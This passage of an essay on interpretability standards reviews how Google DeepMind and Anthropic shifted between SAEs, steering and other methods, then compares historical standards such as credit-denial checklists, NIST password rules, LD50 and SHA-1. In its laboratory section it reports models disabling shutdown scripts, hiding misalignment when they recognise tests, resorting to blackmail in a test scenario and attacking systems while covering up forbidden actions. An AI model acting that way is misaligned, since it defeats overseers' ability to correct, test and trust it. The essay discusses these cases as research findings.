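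If the invented clause required SAEs for detecting deception, current evidence would justify removing the requirement, because linear probes need less compute and have done better. There would be no good reason to delete a clause that merely allowed SAEs as one way to look for false clues in training data.

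## How laboratories changed their priorities

When experiments show that a method does badly at a task, a laboratory still has to decide how many people and how much computing power to give it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published dated accounts of such decisions. No standard required either company to use SAEs or attribution graphs, so the dates give some idea of how quickly a method can stop being central when no rule requires its use.

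### Google DeepMind steps back from SAEs

In April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to apply SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The best way to train SAEs was still unsettled. In January, Anthropic had suggested a new way to reduce the number of dictionary items that never become active. The DeepMind team found that it worked less well than the existing technique, although a modified version was competitive. The team also tried some of Anthropic's suggestions from February and adopted only one. A standard written that spring would have had to leave these details open or choose between the methods of two leading teams.

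Eleven months later, in March 2025, the DeepMind team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues cited the poor results on probing and steering, as well as negative results on making a model forget hazardous knowledge. They also suspected that the field had somewhat overinvested in SAEs.

Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs useful for debugging mysterious failures, and said they might return to them if someone made significant progress on the core problems. In the meantime, they planned to work on model diffing (comparing two versions of a model to see what changed), model organisms of deception, and models that reason at length before answering.

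Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now wanted to choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI, and to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. For example, to prepare for finding hidden goals in future models, one group of researchers can train a model to have a secret goal and see whether another group can discover it. The team also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought.

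It gave two kinds of reason. Models had begun to misbehave in ways worth studying, which gave researchers realistic tasks, and progress on reverse engineering had been disappointing. SAEs still reconstructed activations with a significant error that showed no sign of going away. Networks also tend to compensate when a researcher disables a part, which makes the results of such experiments hard to interpret. And models now worked through long conversations and used tools, so there was far more computation to explain than in a single answer.

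The team also criticized its work in 2024, when it had judged SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a lower error meant for what SAEs could do. The team thinks it would have made much faster progress by evaluating SAEs on practical tasks.

Simple methods were enough in one of the team's investigations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They never had to examine its activations, which would have been expensive. However, the research organisation Palisade later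 found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

### A new set of SAEs from the same team

Less than three weeks after announcing the pragmatic turn, the team released a new suite of SAEs and transcoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with multi-layer tools for tracing circuits. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

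Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. Releasing the suite was compatible with that decision, because a team can supply a tool without trying to improve the theory behind it. McDougall and colleagues were responding to what they call a "surge" of work by researchers who used SAEs. Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that others would use the suite to audit AI agents and to study jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. Spending on SAEs did not fall after the March decision, although that decision alone gave reason to expect it would.

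Ready-made tools can also keep a method in use for years. *HalluSAE*, an April 2026 paper on detecting false statements by language models, uses the original Gemma Scope SAEs from 2024 and the older Gemma 2 model. Because somebody else had already paid to train the SAEs, the experiments could run on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, which many university groups can afford. No standard required the researchers to use these SAEs, but if one had existed, an observer might easily have blamed it for their choice.

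### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's main example of pragmatic work came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to investigate Sonnet's behaviour in tests. A steering vector can come from just two contrasting prompts. For instance, subtracting the activations for a prompt that looks like ordinary use from those for one that looks like a test gives a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". When the team subtracted such a direction from Sonnet's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

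Google DeepMind researchers report that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did no better. They say that in 2024 they would have predicted the opposite, because they had hoped SAEs would make it easier to find clean directions for abstract concepts.

The 8% figure needs some caution because the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, and so caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind researchers doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. They also regard today's alignment tests as highly contrived. "Apply steering" would be a poor requirement because many vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was in a test without changing how it behaved. The result depended on people who tried several vectors and knew what to look for.

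### Anthropic's tools in 2026

Anthropic kept using SAEs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Researchers typically find a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, look for the important features that were active in it, and use those features to monitor other conversations or build an attribution graph.

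Interpreting a conversation with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a lot of work, because an SAE handles one token at a time and even a short conversation can produce thousands of active features. Der and colleagues tested turn-averaged SAEs, which first average the activations over a whole message. If 50 features are active at once, a 500-token message gives an ordinary SAE 25,000 feature activations to interpret, and a turn-averaged one 50. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a description of a message 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out one message from a set of ten (74%, against 95%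 for the ordinary SAE's features).

In May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) wrote in *Circuits Updates* about features that look alike but act differently. Two cross-layer transcoder features were both active on the word "green", but only one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass when suppressed. The other concerned the numerical colour codes that programmers use. Goel and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by their likely effect on an answer. With the usual descriptions, Opus scored about 0.45 on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would score 0.5. When it was told which later features each one influences, its score improved to 0.355. They used the same approach in an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, where only one of several features related to "desperation" could make the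 model resort to blackmail in a test scenario. A report that listed every feature labelled "desperation" would have met a clause like the invented one about deception, but most of the listed features would have been irrelevant to the blackmail.

Several newer techniques have joined these, including the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly, and the J-lens averages these tables over many token positions. Some positions give very noisy results, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, fit a separate table to each group, and give little weight to groups with poor results. Their version, the J++ lens, appeared in October 2026 and also incorporates an improvement from another variant,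 the R-lens, so the technique went through at least three versions in 2026. Because each version is a single linear map at each layer, a researcher can swap in a new one without changing anything else.

Other methods produce whole sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. A natural language autoencoder, which Neuronpedia lists as a new technique, resembles an SAE but uses text in place of the dictionary. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. An auditor can read the output without knowing linear algebra, but a fluent description can still be wrong.

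### Back to single neurons

Researchers unexpectedly returned to individual neurons in 2026, three years after largely abandoning them for SAEs. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. If he is right, researchers can study most neurons directly and have less need for SAEs to untangle them.

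In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

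Reactions to Cammarata's essay varied, even among people in and around OpenAI. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes two OpenAI employees who thought it might be a historic moment, and an observer who reported that specialists, including interpretability researcher Leo Gao, were much calmer. The blogger also points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures behind the reported jump are not directly comparable. Individual employees' comments are a poor guide to what OpenAI's interpretability team is working on, so OpenAI's standing in the table below is based on its older projects.

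The dispute about superposition is still open, but a standards committee that updated its list of methods in 2024 might well have deleted neuron-level analysis as obsolete. A list can do harm by dropping a method too early as well as by keeping it too long.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic described a change similar to DeepMind's. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

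One reason was that people inside the company needed to know why Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another was that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

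This also affects the advice to start with simple methods. In December 2025, the DeepMind team described reading the chain of thought as remarkably convenient and powerful. A year later, Anthropic was investing in methods that use activations, partly because it expected the chain of thought to become less informative. A rule that named the chain of thought as the preferred evidence because it was simple and worked might therefore have become as outdated as one that named SAEs, though the cause would have been a change in the models rather than in the method.

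### The dates compared with a standards timetable

| Date | Laboratory | Method | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Anthropic | Single neurons | Published a way to make more of them understandable |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Single neurons | Project to explain them automatically |
| October 2023 | Anthropic | SAEs | First major paper |
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind | SAEs | Subject of both main goals |
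| By 2024 | OpenAI | SAEs | Applied to its large models |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | SAEs | Fundamental research deprioritised |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Attribution graphs | First published |
| 1 December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Simplest method that works | Recommended approach |
| 19 December 2025 | Google DeepMind | SAEs and transcoders | New public suite |
| May–June 2026 | Anthropic | SAEs and attribution graphs | In use for audits |
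| October 2026 | Anthropic | J-lens | Improved version released |
| October 2026 | Goodfire | Single neurons | Proposed again as the basic unit |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Single neurons | Tested on safety tasks by fellows |
| December 2026 | Anthropic | Methods for current safety work | Priority over full decomposition |

Suppose a committee had begun a specification on SAEs in April 2024, when they were central to DeepMind's plans, and had finished it in two years. The specification would have come out 13 months after the team changed course, and under ISO's rules its first review would be due three years later, in April 2029. Standards can take longer than two years. IEEE's P2976 project is older than any of the events in the table and still has no approved standard. An annual review would catch such a change much sooner, but DeepMind's took only eleven months.

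The worked example on the lifetime of rules depended on the yearly chance that a better method replaces the current one. Anthropic went from neurons to SAEs in 16 months and from SAEs to attribution graphs in 17. If methods are replaced at a constant rate and last a little under a year and a half on average, that chance is roughly 50%. This is well above one third, the chance at which even a one-year rule did more harm than good in the example.

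But 50% is almost certainly too high for the example, which depends on the chance that a rule's method has become worse than an available alternative. The 50% figure is how often a laboratory's research attention shifts, and a laboratory can keep using a method after that happens. Anthropic was still using SAEs in audits 15 months after it published attribution graphs, and it uses both in the same investigations.

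### Reasons a laboratory might drop a good method

A team can leave a method because others are already working on it. The DeepMind researchers choose neglected problems that suit their skills. They remained enthusiastic about SAE research aimed at exposing a scheming model, but noted that it was "not very neglected". Their advice concerns what one additional researcher should do, so it doesn't imply that everyone should stop. They say ambitious reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several.

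Most of the field had not followed DeepMind at the time. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These estimates are rough and count some people twice, but they suggest that DeepMind's decision did not represent the field as a whole.

Researchers also disagree about what interpretability is for. Marks guessed in 2025 that only about 35% of its value would come from discovering unexpected problems, which DeepMind still considered a strong use of SAEs. He expected more value from cases where no dataset isolates the thought researchers want to detect. For example, a model might tell people what it believes or what it thinks they believe, and the two answers are often the same. A DeepMind researcher doubted that this would be a problem in practice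 if people put enough effort into the data. Someone who shares Marks's view could accept every experimental result and still assign more staff to SAEs than DeepMind did.

One commenter objected to the pragmatic approach, arguing that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that a demand for results within ten years would have discouraged it. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. Its rule of thumb is to explore for about two weeks and then check for signs of progress. A method that needs years of preparation would do badly under that rule, even if it would eventually prove valuable.

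The two laboratories reached similar conclusions a year apart, but their conclusions are not independent evidence. Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers commented on drafts of the DeepMind post, and DeepMind used Lindsey's audit as its leading example. The agreement may partly reflect conversations among a few dozen people who know each other.

Finally, a method can disappear from a list of research goals because it has become routine. Few biologists publish on how to improve the light microscope, but most laboratories own one. This seems partly true of SAEs, as DeepMind does less research on the basic technique while others use it more widely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 guide for lay readers, describes a field that has given up hope of "One True Technique" and works with a long list of tools. People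 drafting a standard therefore face a different problem than they would if each method replaced the last. A clause naming SAEs would probably not force laboratories to keep using an obsolete method, but it would single out one of many tools that suit different jobs and whose order of usefulness has changed at least once a year.

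## Past standards that outlived their methods, and some that did not

DeepMind and Anthropic each changed course within about a year, and no rule prevented them. Other fields have had rules about methods for decades, and their histories give some evidence of what happens when a rule isn't updated to reflect new knowledge. The case closest to interpretability is a list of reasons that American lenders can give for refusing credit.

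### The credit-denial checklist

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act took effect in October 1975 and at first banned credit discrimination only by sex or marital status. Congress soon extended it to race, age, religion and other grounds, and required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get them. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rule, Regulation B. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976), the Board planned to include a sample statement of reasons in the revised rule, similar to one in its 1975 rule, and creditors who used the sample would be in compliance.

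The version of *Regulation B* that took effect in March 1977 includes a sample form for telling applicants why they were refused credit. The form lists 19 reasons to tick, such as "insufficient income", "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", followed by "other, specify". Using the form satisfied the rule "if properly completed". A lender could write its own statement instead, but telling an applicant only that they had failed to reach the qualifying score was not enough.

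In 2011 responsibility for the rule passed to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB said its first version "substantially duplicates" the Federal Reserve's. The list, now in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, has 23 reasons plus "other". Ten of the original 19 are still there word for word. The new ones include the number of recent inquiries on a credit report. "Too short a period of residence" is now the less informative "length of residence", so applicants can't tell whether they had lived there for too little time or too much.

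The list has never been compulsory. The CFPB calls the forms "illustrative" and tells lenders to add reasons they commonly use. It also warns that ticking the closest factor is not enough if the lender used a different one. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate. But "proper use" of the form guarantees compliance, so a lender has a good reason to start from it.

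### Choosing the main reason

A lender also has to work out which reasons to report. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two methods for credit scoring systems, both dating back to 1982, but doesn't require any particular method. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases, it reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

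These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose that the pass mark is 60 and a rejected applicant scores 45:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 15 | 20 | 27 |
| Bank references | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| Total | 45 | 62 | 72 |

The largest shortfall is 8 points, for length of employment, when the comparison is with those who just passed, but 12 points, for recent inquiries, when it is with all applicants. Both answers are acceptable under the commentary, so "the principal reason" depends partly on which comparison is used, even when the model is simple enough to calculate by hand.

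The commentary also accepts any other method that gives "substantially similar" results to one of these two. SHAP, which appeared 35 years later, easily meets this test on a scorecard like this one. If the reference is the average of all applicants, SHAP's values of −10, −12 and −5 exactly match the shortfalls in that comparison. But a neural network may not award separate points for each factor, and then it is unclear what a new method's results should resemble. Although the rule allows other methods, it subtly favours the old ones by judging new methods on their agreement with them. It would be better to judge new methods on whether they describe the model correctly.

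Elsewhere, the commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if the applicant would find them odd. It also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. That is sensible advice about readers, but the decision of a model with hundreds of inputs may depend on many more than four of them.

### What the circular added, and what happened to it

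By the 2000s some lenders were using information that almost no one had anticipated in 1977. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs, a reason that nothing on the checklist covers.

Fifteen years later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders using artificial intelligence or complex credit models could not rely on the checklist if its reasons did not specifically and accurately explain their decisions. A lender whose algorithm rejected an applicant because of their profession would probably break the law by giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if the lender thought that profession was broadly related to future income. A lender that cut a credit line because of where a customer shopped would probably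 have to give details such as the type of business, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

The circular is evidence that the CFPB saw a danger of lenders ticking inaccurate boxes, but the agency gave no figures for how many did. It added little to the law, because most of its argument came from comments already attached to the rule. The list had always been open-ended, and lenders had already been warned against simply ticking the closest box, yet the agency still thought they needed a reminder.

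According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with one from 2022 on credit decisions by complex algorithms. The circular is one item in a very long list in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, so its withdrawal is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind about the checklist. A lender that ticks an inaccurate box because it is the closest one still breaks Regulation B, but the only official text that spelled this out for AI has been withdrawn.

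The CFPB has since revised the rule, but none of the core changes concerns the reasons on the form. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists the core changes of April 2026 as those on disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special lending programmes. The amended rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). In August, the commentary still included both of the old ways to select reasons.

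Neglect is only part of the explanation. When Congress required lenders to disclose the credit scores they used, the Federal Reserve Board (2011) proposed new sample notices in March and finished them by July, so the Board could change its forms quickly when a statute required it. An illustrative list with an "other" box creates no such pressure, because nobody can say that the list forbids the right answer.

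*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used in denying them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. A customer could find a wrong salary this way without anyone choosing a principal reason. But they wouldn't be able to tell from a long printout which item mattered.

The duty to "be specific and accurate" applied to neural networks without amendment, and the checklist did not force lenders to keep an old method of explanation. The weakness was combining a ready-made list with a promise of legal safety. An interpretability standard would have the same weakness if it listed sparse autoencoder features as an example and treated their proper use as compliance.

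### Password rules

Many people still have passwords with a capital letter, a digit and a symbol because of a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Bill Burr, a manager there, wrote it in 2003, and NIST published it in 2004 as Special Publication 800-63. It was meant for federal agencies, but companies and other public bodies used it too.

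The guideline's main requirement was a limit on an outcome. At one common security level, an attacker guessing online could have no more than a 1 in 16,384 chance of finding a password during its lifetime. The trouble came from an appendix for estimating that chance, which measured a password's strength in bits, each of which doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A user-chosen password got 4 bits for the first character, 2 for each of the next seven, and 6 more if the system required capitals and non-letters. An eight-character password under that rule was therefore worth 4 + 14 + 6 = 24 bits, or about 17 million possibilities.

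This would be reasonable if people put capitals and digits in unpredictable places, but they usually put the capital first and the digit last, so "Password1" earns the bonus. Burr had little real data on passwords and relied on older guidance. In December 2009, hackers took 32 million unencrypted passwords from the company RockYou, which gave researchers real data to check against. Matt Weir and colleagues attacked large sets of leaked passwords in 2010 and concluded that NIST's estimate was not a valid measure of security.

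The case for regular changes had an equally respectable origin. A US Defense Department guideline from 1985 calculated the chance of a successful guess as:

P = L × R / S

Here L is the password's lifetime, R is the attacker's guessing rate and S is the number of possible passwords. With a million possibilities and 100 guesses a day, P is 3.65% over a year and 0.9% over 90 days. But the attacker can keep guessing after each change, so the chance of guessing at least one of four successive 90-day passwords is still 1 − 0.991⁴, or about 3.6%. Expiry mainly helps against somebody who already has the old password, and only if the new one is hard to derive from it. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested that in 2010 on thousands of old accounts at the University of North Carolina. For 41% of the accounts, they could work out a later password from an earlier one within seconds.

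NIST revised the guideline in 2011 and 2013 and kept the appendix. In June 2017 it reversed its advice, saying that organisations should not impose composition rules or routine password changes. They should instead check new passwords against lists of common and stolen ones, and require a change when there is evidence of a breach. Burr told the Wall Street Journal that August, "Much of what I did I now regret." In its 2025 revision, NIST changed "should not" to "shall not" and set a minimum of 15 characters for passwords used alone.

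Seven years from good evidence to a reversal is slow, but other bodies have taken longer. The June 2024 version of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, still required passwords to contain both letters and digits. Where a password was the only safeguard, it also required either a change every 90 days or continuous analysis of the account's security. The card industry's rule is about as old as NIST's, so it is not simply a copy, and NIST had no power to repeal it. A shop that takes cards answers to its PCI assessor, so it may still make staff change their passwords every quarter even if it knows that NIST has reversed its advice.

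The episode also complicates the idea that rules about outcomes are safe. The outcome NIST specified was fine, but most organisations ignored it and copied the bonus for capitals and symbols, because an administrator can switch that on and an auditor can see it.

### The LD50 test

The LD50 of a substance is the dose that kills half of a group of animals. J. W. Trevan introduced it in Britain in 1927 to standardise drugs such as digitalis, whose strength varied from batch to batch. Pharmacologists had been looking for the smallest lethal dose, but that depends heavily on whether the group includes an unusually weak animal. The dose that kills half varies much less from group to group, so two laboratories could compare batches.

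Regulators later used the same number to classify industrial chemicals, pesticides and household products by how poisonous they were. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the LD50 test as Test Guideline 401. It called for at least 30 animals, with ten at each of three or more doses. OECD members also agreed to accept one another's safety data if laboratories followed the guidelines, so a company could run the test once and use the result in every member country.

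Scientific doubts were already well known. Gerhard Zbinden and Marilena Flury-Roversi argued in the same year that a precise LD50 told toxicologists little about the danger to people. The figure varied with the animals' age, sex, diet and housing, and results for the same substance could differ several-fold between laboratories. Sorting substances into four or five danger classes for labelling also requires little precision.

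In 1984, the British Toxicology Society proposed an alternative called the fixed-dose procedure, in which researchers give a few animals one of several set doses and look for clear signs of poisoning rather than death. Thirty-three laboratories tested it on 20 substances, and the OECD adopted it in 1992. Another method, the up-and-down procedure, doses one animal at a time. If the animal survives, the next gets a higher dose, and if it dies, the next gets a lower one. This usually takes six to nine animals.

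The old guideline, 401, remained in force alongside the new ones for ten years after 1992. Companies had no scientific reason to prefer it, but they could compare its results with decades of earlier LD50 values, and officials knew how to interpret them. Some authorities also preferred a test that produced a number. The OECD's members eventually agreed to delete 401 once they had revised three alternatives, and they did so in December 2002. After that, new studies using the old method were no longer guaranteed acceptance abroad.

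Deleting the guideline worked where adding alternatives had not, but the LD50 itself remained in use. International labelling rules still define toxicity classes by LD50 ranges, and the up-and-down procedure still estimates an LD50. Makers of botulinum toxin kept using mice to measure each batch's strength, which is close to Trevan's original purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration did not approve Allergan's cell-based replacement until 2011.

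### SHA-1, a method with an end date

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, called its fingerprint. A digital signature is usually computed from the fingerprint, so anyone who can find two files with the same fingerprint (a collision) can get a signature on a harmless document and attach it to a harmful one. SHA-1, which NIST standardised in 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints, and finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

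In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method for finding SHA-1 collisions in fewer than 2⁶⁹ hash operations, about 2,000 times fewer than brute force requires. The attack still took too much computation to carry out, but in 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new digital signatures by the end of 2010. It later moved the deadline to the end of 2013. NIST had already published a replacement, the SHA-2 family, in 2002.

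Browser makers then forced websites to stop using SHA-1, which NIST could not do. They announced dates after which their browsers would reject website certificates signed with SHA-1, and the main browsers were rejecting them by early 2017. When researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint that February, most of the public web had already stopped using it.

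Not everyone could meet the schedule for retiring SHA-1. In 2016 the payment company Worldpay found that thousands of its card terminals could not handle anything newer, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, agreed to an exception for a handful of certificates. In December 2022 NIST set 31 December 2030 as the date for retiring SHA-1 from all its remaining uses. That is 25 years after the first serious attack, longer than the LD50 guideline existed. Unlike the LD50 guideline, however, SHA-1 was retired from its dangerous uses first, on dates known in advance.

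### MIAME, which fixed the report

Microarrays are small slides that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Around 2000, laboratories used many kinds of slide and processed the results in different ways, and readers often could not tell what a paper's authors had done. In response, Alvis Brazma and colleagues published *Minimum information about a microarray experiment*, or MIAME, in 2001. It lists what researchers should report under six headings: the design of the experiment, the design of the array, the samples, the laboratory procedure, the measurements, and how they adjusted measurements to make them comparable. Nature and other journals began to require it the following year.

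Under MIAME, researchers report which statistical method they used, but the standard does not prescribe one. In 2003, soon after MIAME was introduced, Rafael Irizarry and colleagues published a new way of processing data from a popular type of array. Many laboratories soon adopted it, without having to wait for a committee. Because MIAME also calls for raw data, others could apply the new method to old experiments.

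The same group of researchers also tried to standardize a file format, a computer language called MAGE-ML. Most biologists found it too complicated, and a simpler, spreadsheet-based format appeared in 2006. The requirement about content survived both the change of format and the decline of microarrays, since the researchers' society wrote a similar requirement for the sequencing methods that replaced microarrays.

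MIAME was less successful at making results reproducible. In 2009, John Ioannidis and colleagues tried to repeat the analyses in 18 microarray papers from Nature Genetics, a journal that required data to be public. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six and failed with ten, mostly because data or details of the processing were missing. MIAME avoided freezing the method, but somebody still needs to check that researchers follow a reporting rule.

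### What persistence went with

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain why a standard persists.

| Case | From contrary evidence to official change | Similar rules elsewhere | Legal safety | Owner | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit checklist | 15 years to the circular (2008–2023), since withdrawn | Same forms serve a second statute | Strong | Federal Reserve, then CFPB | None |
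| Password rules | 7 years at NIST (2010–2017) | Many, including PCI DSS | Mainly in audits | NIST, for its own text only | None |
| LD50 | 21 years (1981–2002) | National chemical rules | Strong | OECD, by agreement of members | None before deletion |
| SHA-1 | 1 year to a first instruction to stop (2005–2006) | Many | Moderate | NIST and browser makers | Several |
| MIAME | No reversal | Journal policies | None, but needed to publish | The researchers' society | None |

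The starting dates are debatable. If the case against the LD50 were dated from the validation of the fixed-dose procedure in 1990, the delay would be 12 years. For lenders' use of unusual data, 2008 is only a convenient marker.

Legal safety is the factor most clearly linked to how long a standard lasts. In the two cases where following the standard guaranteed acceptance, it stayed in place longest after people knew its faults. This fits the earlier theoretical example, in which a penalty for lacking the old evidence removed the gain from switching.

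Copying also preserves rules, both good and bad. Journals copied MIAME into their policies, and no harm came of it. Copying is harmful when the original owner of a rule corrects a mistake but cannot update the copies, as happened with passwords. Browser makers had the rare advantage of being able to reach nearly every website at once.

Every standard had an owner, so a missing owner explains little here. The owners differed in their powers and incentives. The OECD needed its members' agreement, NIST could change its own text alone, and the CFPB could have revised the checklist but had no pressing reason to.

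Only SHA-1 had end dates, but it also had a tested replacement and mathematical proof of its weakness. Any of these might have been enough to make people switch, so we can't safely credit the end dates alone.

### The standards nobody writes about

These five cases are famous, which makes it hard to learn from them how often standards fail. Suppose that 5 out of 100 standards outlive their methods, and that writers cover four of those five but only two of the 95 that aged well. Two thirds of the six stories would then be about failure, although the true rate is 5%.

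The same institutions have also had many uneventful successes. NIST standardised the AES encryption method in 2001, specifying one technique in complete detail, and reissued the text in 2023 with only editorial changes. In 1983 the OECD adopted a guideline for the Ames test, which uses bacteria to detect chemicals that damage DNA. Laboratories still use it after several updates. Both standards had legal weight, many copies and no end date, so these features don't necessarily lead to stagnation, even though the LD50 alone would suggest they do.

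These five selected cases can show how a standard comes to outlast its method, but not how often that happens. A fairer study would record, for every test guideline the OECD adopted in 1981, when a better test became available and when the guideline changed. It could then compare guidelines with and without a given feature.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a frozen method can remove the demand for better ones, and methods that nobody developed leave no record. Toxicologists invented alternatives to the LD50 while it was required, but we cannot know whether they would have done so ten years earlier without the requirement.

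### How far the cases apply to interpretability

Interpretability changes faster than any of these fields. SHA-1 lasted ten years before a serious attack, far longer than SAEs stayed central to DeepMind's plans. NIST's seven-year delay over passwords was longer than the entire history of SAEs on language models.

Evidence that a method has failed is also weaker in interpretability. A SHA-1 collision is indisputable because anyone can hash the two files and compare the results. Leaked passwords gave researchers evidence that was nearly as conclusive. Interpretability has had a few results of that kind, such as the test of SAE description scores on random models, but the dispute over probing is more typical. A committee might therefore wait a long time for proof that a required method had failed.

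Reassuringly, a laboratory can change its interpretability method without breaking anyone else's software. Hash functions are harder to replace because two computers must use the same one to check a signature.

MIAME is probably the closest match, since it was written for a young technique with rival ways of analysing the data and a research community small enough to contact directly. Journals could require biologists to deposit their raw data publicly, but an AI company's activations come from a model it may want to keep secret, so a similar rule would have to specify who outside the company could see them.

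## What comparability would gain

MIAME was worth the paperwork because it let biologists compare results from different laboratories. Interpretability researchers often cannot compare their results, even when they study the same small network. A dispute that began in 2023 shows how much work this can cause.

### One network, three explanations

The network in the dispute combines permutations, which are ways of rearranging items. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 120. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the one that matches their combined effect. It has only one hidden layer, and researchers can check its answers for all 14,400 possible pairs, so it is far easier to study than a language model.

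Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network multiplies matrices. Matrices can represent rearrangements so that multiplying two of them gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. In their account, the network multiplies the matrices for the two rearrangements it is given, then multiplies the result by the matrix for the reverse of each possible answer. It picks the answer whose product has the largest trace (the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal).

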